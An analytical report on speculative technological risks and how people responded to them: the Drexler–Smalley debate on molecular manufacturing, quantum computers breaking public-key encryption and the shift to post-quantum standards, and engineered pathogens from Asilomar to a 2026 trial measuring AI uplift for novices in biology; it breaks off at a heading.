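"Grey goo" was Drexler's name for the same doubling out of control. *Engines of Creation* imagines a microscopic machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours the population has doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before that, but a machine that could feed on living things would have a large supply of material. Some bacteria double nearly as fast in good conditions and have not overrun the Earth, because food runs out and other organisms eat them. The fear was that an engineered replicator could digest almost anything and would be too tough for other organisms to eat. This fear reached a wide public through an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002.

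### Smalley's objections and the replies

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. He said that reading Drexler's book had started his work in nanotechnology. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he answered "never" to the question of how soon tiny robots would arrive.

Smalley called one of his reasons the fat fingers problem. How an atom bonds depends on all the atoms close to it, so a robot that inserts one atom has to control its neighbours too, and he thought that would take an extra arm for each. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the space, which is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. Hal Finney (2001), who posted extracts from the article to a mailing list, thought it held nothing new for anyone who knew Smalley's earlier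 criticisms.

Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so an arm only has to hold the molecule. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, take Drexler's side and add that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can lie on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can push single atoms. If that proved too clumsy, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and the machine would only have to fit them together. Smalley maintained in 2003 that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but this is hard to reconcile with Ho and Lee's experiment, which used only one tip.

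He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because the atoms of the hand would bond to the atom they were carrying and often fail to release it in the right place. Each piece does have to end up bonded more firmly to the product than to the tool. Drexler designed a step to get round this, in which a tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the product, twists a quarter turn to break half of a double bond, and pulls to break the other half. Freitas and Merkle pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that links amino acids into proteins in the order the genes specify. It picks up and releases its parts without trouble, so stickiness cannot rule out every machine of this kind. But the ribosome makes only proteins, so stickiness might still rule out a machine that builds diamond.

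Smalley changed his argument in the letters that Baum published. He accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome can do precise chemistry, but wrote that enzymes work in water, and that machinery that works in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He also asked where the robot would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes or living cells. He said they would do their chemistry without a solvent and include spares to cope with errors and broken parts, as computer engineers do. Six months later, he said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water, according to *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. Smalley had overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s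 that some work in organic solvents with hardly any of it.

Smalley's final letter made a better objection. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. Many atoms move at once during a reaction and must follow a particular path, but the arm controls only a few of their movements. Smalley compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. Drexler had already said that engineers could choose other conditions or another product if a reaction went wrong. He calculated that well-chosen reactions would run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley suspected that the list of reactions that really worked would be "very, very short", and only experiments could show whether he was right. A few reliable reactions might be enough to grow a crystal, but they might not be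 enough for a factory that copies itself, which has to make arms, conveyors and computers.

None of this showed that molecular manufacturing could never work. Freitas and Merkle note that one working design would prove it feasible, whereas proving it impossible would require ruling out every design anyone might think of. They compare chemists who pass judgment on molecular factories to Admiral Leahy, who said the atomic bomb would never go off. But nobody had a working design in 2004, and Leahy's mistake is weak evidence unless someone also counts the doubters who turned out to be right.

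### Grey goo and the review of 2006

Smalley also worried about the effect on the public. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays for the occasion. Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He also feared that such talk would weaken public support for the field. Drexler, by contrast, thought the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research.

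By then Drexler's factory designs had "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", which were what the children feared. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that manufacturers would never need a free-living replicator. Such a machine would have to find its own fuel and raw materials and carry the equipment to process them, while a factory would be supplied with purified chemicals and electricity. It would be far harder to design than a factory and no better at making products, so nobody was likely to create one by accident. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might build one on purpose, but they were more worried about weapons made by ordinary nanofactories. Their paper weakens the case for an accident but doesn't reduce the risk of an arms race, because a desktop factory could still build another factory.

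Drexler asked in both his letters for an independent scientific review. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published one in 2006. They found that people could calculate the speed, error rate and range of reactions of molecular manufacturing systems in theory but could not yet predict them with confidence, and they recommended funding experiments to test the theory. This left open the question Smalley had raised in his final letter.

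### What exists in 2026

No one has published a demonstration of a nanofactory, or of any machine that builds a wide range of products molecule by molecule. The closest achievements are narrow. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM spelled out the company's name by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a cold metal surface. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule that moves along a track and joins up amino acids in order, but it took about twelve hours to make each link. A ribosome can make around twenty links a second, nearly a million times faster. Biochemists now routinely design new proteins, and Drexler counted protein engineering as a step towards his goal. But none of this work has produced a device that can copy itself.

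The forecasts that gave dates have done badly. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory. They started from the 45 years between the first hand-operated self-copying mechanism, a set of blocks in 1957, and the first automatic one, a LEGO robot in 2002. Biologists had assembled living amoebas by hand from parts of other amoebas in 1970 and 1974, so Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to those dates. One interval between two toy mechanisms is weak evidence for a forecast. Their biology forecast, that someone would build an artificial bacterium within a decade, did better. In 2010 Craig Venter's team got a bacterial cell running on a genome they had made chemically.

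Freitas and Merkle predicted that the date of molecular manufacturing's arrival would depend far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. The history of funding gives this some support. In 1990, *Nanotechnology Critique* described a chip engineer, a chemist and Drexler using the word "nanotechnology" for three different things, and the large American research programme of the 2000s mostly funded the engineer's and the chemist's kinds. The New Atlantis, an American journal, claimed in 2004 that politicians had Drexler's version in mind when they talked about the field's industrial promise. But according to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, which favours Drexler, the programme's leaders rejected assemblers as a goal, and people defended that decision by citing Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible.

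Lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Smalley had no influence over what China or Russia funded, and anyone could buy *Nanosystems*. Several governments started work on a bomb within three years of the discovery of fission, but none has announced a serious attempt at a nanofactory in more than thirty years. The obvious difference is that physicists in 1939 could see uranium split in their own laboratories, while Drexler had no similar experiment to show. Nobody has refuted the idea, but it is unproven and has turned out much harder than its supporters expected. Smalley had once said that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted this against him in 2003, but so far only the part about time has proved correct.

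The idea also survives in writing about AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) name "highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing" among the technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring forward by years or decades. For this technology, they cite a 2013 book by Drexler.

### If and then

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought this whole style of discussion was a mistake. His paper *If and Then* (2007) describes sentences that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that demands attention now. One of his examples is that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies. The second half of the sentence takes the "if" for granted, although nobody has given a reason to believe it.

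Nordmann says this trick makes remote possibilities look like foresight. He also calls ethical concern a scarce resource and says people should not squander it on incredible futures while real developments, such as the toxicity of the tiny particles that industry already makes, need attention. He distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, from what people can build. Drexler's calculations are mostly about physical possibility. Nordmann's model of good practice is the response to global warming, in which politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

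The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought people should give their attention to whatever is most valuable, speculative or not. She also pointed out that, by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, we should prepare for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

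Nordmann has the better record so far on molecular manufacturing, since planning for global abundance in 2007 was premature. But his sense of what was incredible was not reliable. He criticised a workshop's projection that brain implants, which had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, might at that rate approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation. These implants pick up the attempt to speak, so Nordmann was still right that nobody was reading thoughts. He also criticised Bostrom for arguing that human-level AI by 2050 deserved attention because nobody could be sure it would not happen. Bostrom's argument was weak, but the possibility looks much less remote now than it did then.

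Roache's argument depends on the probability that grey goo would kill everyone alive, which nobody knows. If it were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives, and a large research programme to prevent it would be cheap by comparison. If it were one in ten billion, the expected loss would be less than one life. We can't tell from the dispute between Drexler and Smalley which figure is closer. Nordmann's complaint that speculation makes scenarios seem more probable than they are is the most important one in this case, but Roache expressly sets it aside.

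A review of the chemistry would still have been sensible in 2003, and both philosophers could have supported it. It would have cost very little compared with what was at stake if Drexler was right, and Nordmann says the first step should be to find out what new capabilities we might actually face. Reorganising the economy or banning a branch of chemistry would have cost far more and required a much better estimate of the odds.

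## Quantum computers and the encryption they could break

Like Drexler's factory, a large quantum computer is a machine that people have described in detail but not built. Unlike with the factory, mathematicians have proved what it could do. In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a method such a computer could use to break the encryption that protects banking, software updates and most private messages. Engineers have since calculated how large the machine would have to be, and cryptographers have designed replacement encryption that it should not be able to break. Defenders have had three decades of warning, and we can measure their progress.

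### Public keys

Traditional codes require both sides to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

In the RSA system, the public key contains a large number *N*, which the receiver made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Multiplying them is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from *N*. In the common version, RSA-2048, *N* can have up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*).

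Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem that is easy in only one direction. A computer takes a point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. The starting and finishing points are public, but working out the number of additions from them is extremely hard. These systems match RSA's security with much shorter keys, typically 256 bits, so many newer products, including Bitcoin, use them.

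A web browser uses public keys only at the start of a visit, to check that the site is genuine and to agree on a shared key for an ordinary cipher. A quantum computer would do little to help break that cipher. But anyone who can break the opening exchange gets the shared key and can read everything that follows.

### Factoring 15

Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can start with a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide each power of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4.

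Since the fourth remainder is 1, 7⁴ − 1 must be a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with 15. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, for example because the period is odd, but at least half work when the number being factored is a product of two different odd primes.

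An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For RSA-2048 the period can have hundreds of digits, so a computer that worked through the remainders one by one would never reach the first repeat.

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A row of qubits can therefore hold a combination of all the exponents at once, and the machine can compute the remainders for all of them together. Reading the qubits at this point would give only one exponent, at random, so Shor's method first makes the parts of the combination interfere like waves, and results that don't fit the period cancel out. With 16 exponents and a period of 4, the only possible readings are 0, 4, 8 and 12. A reading of 4 is a quarter of 16, which shows that the period is 4. A reading of 0 is useless, and the machine has to run again. A similar search breaks elliptic-curve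 cryptography.

### Physical and logical qubits

Existing quantum computers can factor very small numbers with Shor's algorithm, but not much more. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports that a public IBM machine factored 15 and 21 in tests but nothing large, even though it had far more qubits than the machines that first factored those numbers.

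Errors are the obstacle to breaking encryption with a quantum computer. A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom, and slight disturbances cause errors in it. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for a machine without error correction at thousands of operations, whereas breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of error-free operations.

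A logical qubit spreads the information of one qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can find and correct errors as it runs. This works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because otherwise the extra qubits add errors faster than the machine can remove them. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip has achieved error rates below the threshold. But error correction takes many physical qubits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) includes one estimate of about 6,190 logical qubits and 20 million physical ones, or over 3,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

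### The shrinking machine

Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå made that estimate in 2019. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut it to under a million with the same hardware assumptions. In March 2026 two papers gave low estimates for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) came from a team led from Google, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came from a team at the company Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology. Pappalardo and most of his colleagues work at Alice & Bob, a French company that makes "cat qubits", superconducting circuits with built-in resistance to one of the two main kinds of error.

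| Estimate | Code to break | Physical qubits | Running time | Type of qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Superconducting |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | 10 days or less | Single atoms |
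| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Single atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 29,600 | 1 hour | Cat qubits |

The largest machines that *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists have 1,121 and 1,180 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits reach 48 and 96. Gidney's upper limit of a million physical qubits is about 850 times the larger machine's total, but the cat-qubit machine would need only about 19 times that total.

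A factor of 19 understates the remaining gap, because the estimates rest on optimistic assumptions about hardware. The cat-qubit figure assumes that a qubit can go about a hundred years without accidentally flipping from 0 to 1, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The figure for atoms assumes a round of error correction every millisecond, but a recent experiment took several milliseconds per round. Atomic machines have computed with up to 500 qubits, and the 6,100-atom array that Cain and colleagues mention has only held its atoms in place. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that even Gidney's more conservative design assumes every qubit on the chip works. Each company has also made its estimate for the kind of machine it is trying to build.

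The RSA estimates of 2019 and 2025 make the fairest comparison, because only the method changed. The estimate fell twentyfold in six years, equivalent to halving about every seventeen months. Much of the fall came from using approximate arithmetic. People had widely assumed that arithmetic on an *n*-bit number needs at least *n* logical qubits, but in 2024 three researchers in France showed that approximate arithmetic needs only about half as many. Their version took roughly a thousand times as many steps as the 2019 design, and Gidney then cut that number more than a hundredfold.

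Google's team withheld the circuits behind its elliptic-curve estimate and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits work without seeing them. Szilard had asked physicists for similar restraint in 1939. Google's secret lasted about three months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) published circuits that need about the same computing resources.

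Outsiders may not be able to tell when quantum computers are close to breaking today's encryption. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps as engineers overcome each obstacle, so the number of qubits is a poor guide to how much remains to be done. If a team solved every scaling problem before trying to break a small 32-bit curve, it might break the full 256-bit curve soon afterwards. Babbush and colleagues think a public demonstration on 32 bits could mean that the switch to new encryption has already come too late.

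### What the experts expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has surveyed specialists since 2019 on when a quantum computer will be able to factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours. They choose from ranges of probability, so the institute reports two averages, one using the bottom of each range and one using the top. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the latest survey, reports averages of 28 and 49 per cent for the next ten years, and 51 and 70 per cent for the next fifteen.

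The upper ten-year figure rose from 27 per cent in 2022 (Global Risk Institute, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*) to 31 per cent in 2023 and 34 per cent in 2024 (Mosca and Piani 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*), before the jump to 49 per cent.

That jump is hard to interpret. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, a review of the survey, that only 26 experts answered, down from 37 two years earlier, and that the middle range runs from 30 to 70 per cent. If two or three people change their minds, the average can move a lot. None of the 26 is based in China. The earliest surveys also gave higher figures for the mid-2030s than the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so opinion has not moved steadily in one direction. However, the experts answered before the 2026 estimates came out, and those estimates would presumably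 have raised their answers.

Nobody knows yet whether these experts are well calibrated. In 2023 they put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within five years at 11 per cent at most, so the first real test comes in 2028. If none exists by the end of that year, that will be mild evidence in their favour, though a forecaster who had ruled one out entirely would have done slightly better.

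### Who gains from a secret machine

An intelligence agency with a quantum computer that could break encryption would gain most by keeping it secret, because its targets would rush to replace their encryption if they knew. Britain kept secret until the 1970s that it had read Germany's Enigma messages in the Second World War. Most of the 22 experts who answered the survey's question on covert research thought such research could shift the date by two years or more.

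Such an agency could also read old messages by copying encrypted traffic today, storing it, and waiting for a machine that can decrypt it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) cites the risk that adversaries are already doing this as one reason for acting. We don't know how much traffic anyone has stored, but new encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied.

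A thief would have less reason to wait. Babbush and colleagues count about 1.7 million bitcoin in an early type of address that permanently displays its public key. With a fast machine, a thief could even steal a payment in progress. The machine could do half the work in advance and finish about nine minutes after the payer revealed the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that the thief finishes first is e^(−9/10), or about 41 per cent. Such thefts might be the first public sign that the machine exists.

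Reading a rival's messages would be a large advantage but probably not a decisive lead. The rival can switch to existing encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and spies can get access in other ways, such as through stolen passwords and the software flaws that AI systems now help to find.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the survey, devised a test of whether an organisation has left it too late to change its encryption. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break its current encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some of its data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

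Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to change its systems. A quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 12 years. The hospital fails the test by six years, because 10 + 8 is 18. A record sent today is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 10, but a record sent in year 5 has to stay secret until year 15, and anyone who copied it could use the machine to read it in year 12. Everything sent under the old encryption between year 2 and year 8 is exposed. To pass, the hospital would have to finish the change within two years. If it can't, it could at least move its most sensitive records first.

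In this example, none of the hospital's data is exposed yet, although people often summarise the test by saying that the data is "already exposed". The hospital will expose some unless it speeds up. If *x* is 15, today's records are exposed too, however fast the hospital moves.

Nobody knows *z*, but the survey gives a rough idea of the odds. If the experts are right, a message copied today that must stay secret for ten years has a 28 to 49 per cent chance of becoming readable before then. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* calls fears of a near-term threat premature and predicts that machines of about a million qubits will take another 10 to 15 years of work. The survey and the paper can both be right, because even 10 to 15 years is too short for an organisation that has long-lived secrets and is slow to change its systems.

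### Changing the locks

The American standards agency, NIST, began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, depends on the difficulty of solving a large set of equations with small errors added. No known method, including Shor's, can solve these quickly.

That is weaker than a proof. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate in the competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many companies therefore use hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

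Official deadlines have moved closer. ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized* reports that NIST had proposed to finish the change by 2035, and that Australia's signals agency advises organisations to finish by 2030. The American order of June 2026 requires the government's most important systems to adopt new methods of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Keys come first because spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, whereas forging a signature requires a working quantum computer. Canada wants its high-priority government systems done by the end of 2031, and the European Union expects operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. Defense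 One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a second order the same day to speed up the building of quantum computers. That would shorten Mosca's *z*, while the first order is meant to shorten *y*.

The best measurements of progress come from Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. It switched on hybrid encryption by default in October 2022. By its review of 2025, 52 per cent of the traffic it measured used the new protection. *Cloudflare Report*, from heise online, attributes the rise to browser updates. In March 2026 the company said the share was over 60 per cent for traffic sent to its network by people rather than automated programs, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Announces SASE Supporting Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

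These numbers cover only the agreement on keys between the visitor and Cloudflare. The link from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use the old method. Signatures are further behind, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cloudflare expects to be fully protected only by 2029. No comparable count exists for bank networks, factory controls or satellites, which are much harder to update than a browser.

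### Whether the response can come first

More than half the web traffic Cloudflare measures is already protected against code-breaking quantum computers, which most of the surveyed experts don't expect for years. Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, could suggest no defence against a fission bomb except the threat of another bomb.

Shor's proof convinced cryptographers that a working quantum computer would break RSA before anyone had built one, so they could start on replacements while the largest machines had a handful of qubits. It also helped that the replacements run on ordinary computers, and that a few browser makers could send them to billions of people in routine updates that most never noticed. Drexler's critics and supporters had no agreed proof to start from, and nobody knew what a defence against his factories would look like.

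The response will still come too late for some people. Messages copied before the change will become readable when the machine arrives, and some will still matter. Up to 2.3 million bitcoin are in vulnerable addresses that nobody seems to use any more, often because the owners have lost their keys, and no update can move those coins without the owners. The timing is tightest for digital signatures. If the machine arrives in the early 2030s, governments that meet their deadlines will replace the old signatures only just in time, and a car or power-station controller that still accepts them could install a forged software update.

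## Engineered pathogens, from the 1975 Asilomar conference to AI assistance

Because a virus copies itself, turning one into a weapon would not take the industry needed to build an atomic bomb. If a few people with modest equipment could engineer a virus that spreads easily and often kills, they might do harm on a scale that only states have managed so far. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, warn that synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) could destabilise the world. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds that AI increases the range of people who might be able to make such a weapon, from "lone wolves" to state-backed groups.

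An engineered pathogen would give its makers only the power to destroy. Nobody could aim a pandemic, so it would not give them a decisive lead. People disagree about how hard such a weapon is to make and how fast everyone else could respond. Biologists had an early version of this argument in the 1970s, although they were worried about accidents.

### The pause of 1974

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg published a way of joining DNA from different species to make recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how his colleague Robert Pollack became alarmed before the paper came out. Berg was working with a virus that carries tumour genes, and Pollack feared for laboratory workers if those genes got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to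 put them there, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put the work on hold.

Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had engineered DNA that worked inside living *E. coli*. Worried scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of prominent biologists published a letter asking everyone to stop certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the danger. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory seems to have complied.

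About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had very little data. Most agreed that the research should continue under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their two principles, that scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk.

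The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out, and three levels of biological protection. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored the rules.

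It took twelve years to get from Hiroshima to an international nuclear inspection agency, but only three to get from the first engineered bacteria to national rules. This was partly because one agency funded most of the research, and partly because rules served the scientists' own interests. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they wanted to get on with their research and did not want outsiders to write the rules.

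### How the fears fared

By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated". The rules are unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of harm, because it continued after the NIH began to relax them within a few years. Some scientists had said from the start that the experiments carried no risk, and Berg accepts that they were right. The hopes of 1975 were also too high, since new drugs and crops took longer than the scientists had predicted.

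The pause was still defensible, because it delayed research only briefly and nobody in 1974 could show that the danger was small. But the episode doesn't support the claim that biologists' alarms about their own field, such as the recent one over mirror bacteria, tend to be right.

Critics also complained that Asilomar ignored biological warfare. Berg replied that such possibilities were "still far in the future", but the Soviet government was then setting up a secret programme to make weapons using genetic engineering. It had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar and forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty now has 188 member states but still no system for checking that they obey it.

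Imperiale and Casadevall credit the convention with keeping people safe, and note that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another in the fifty years since. But states may have held back for other reasons. Cross and Carus (2025) argue that biological weapons have shown little military or strategic value, citing how rarely anyone has used them. Their argument is less reassuring about a group that just wants to kill a lot of people.

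### From knowledge to a working weapon

Scientific knowledge was not enough for the big state programmes to produce excellent weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) sums up the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". The book draws on interviews with scientists who worked in them and concludes that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely do what their makers hoped, however much a government spends. Specialised experience matters a great deal because living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and behave unpredictably. An earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that secrecy makes this worse by restricting how knowledge spreads inside a programme.

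Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, is the best-known example of a small group that tried to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The cult kept trying despite repeated failures. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study that drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig argues that the biological programme failed because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

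Bleek counts only one other known attempt of this kind by a non-state attacker, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at an American army laboratory. If so, he already had the practical experience needed to turn knowledge into a weapon, because he had spent his career working with anthrax. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, but they fit the view that practical experience is what attackers usually lack.

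An AI system might supply some of that experience by acting as a tutor. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this would not remove the barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable guess in January 2024, and researchers have since tested part of it.

### A trial with beginners

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus, three of which formed the core sequence. Staff set goals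 and taught safety but gave no technical instruction.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of an effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The most notable difference was on the one core task that most people managed, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

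Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect (1) and some harm (below 1). The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because Hong and colleagues added it after the study.

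The trial was too small to measure AI's effect reliably when so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished on average instead of five, and the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, though it is fairly good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks.

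The participants did use the AI, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But it often got technical details wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a movement by watching it than by reading about it.

Almost everyone had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result beforehand, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

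| Share expected to finish the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

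The trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the job into separate, simplified tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. The trial also did not cover people with scientific training, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Its AI systems are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues say their trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

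### How the companies rate their own models

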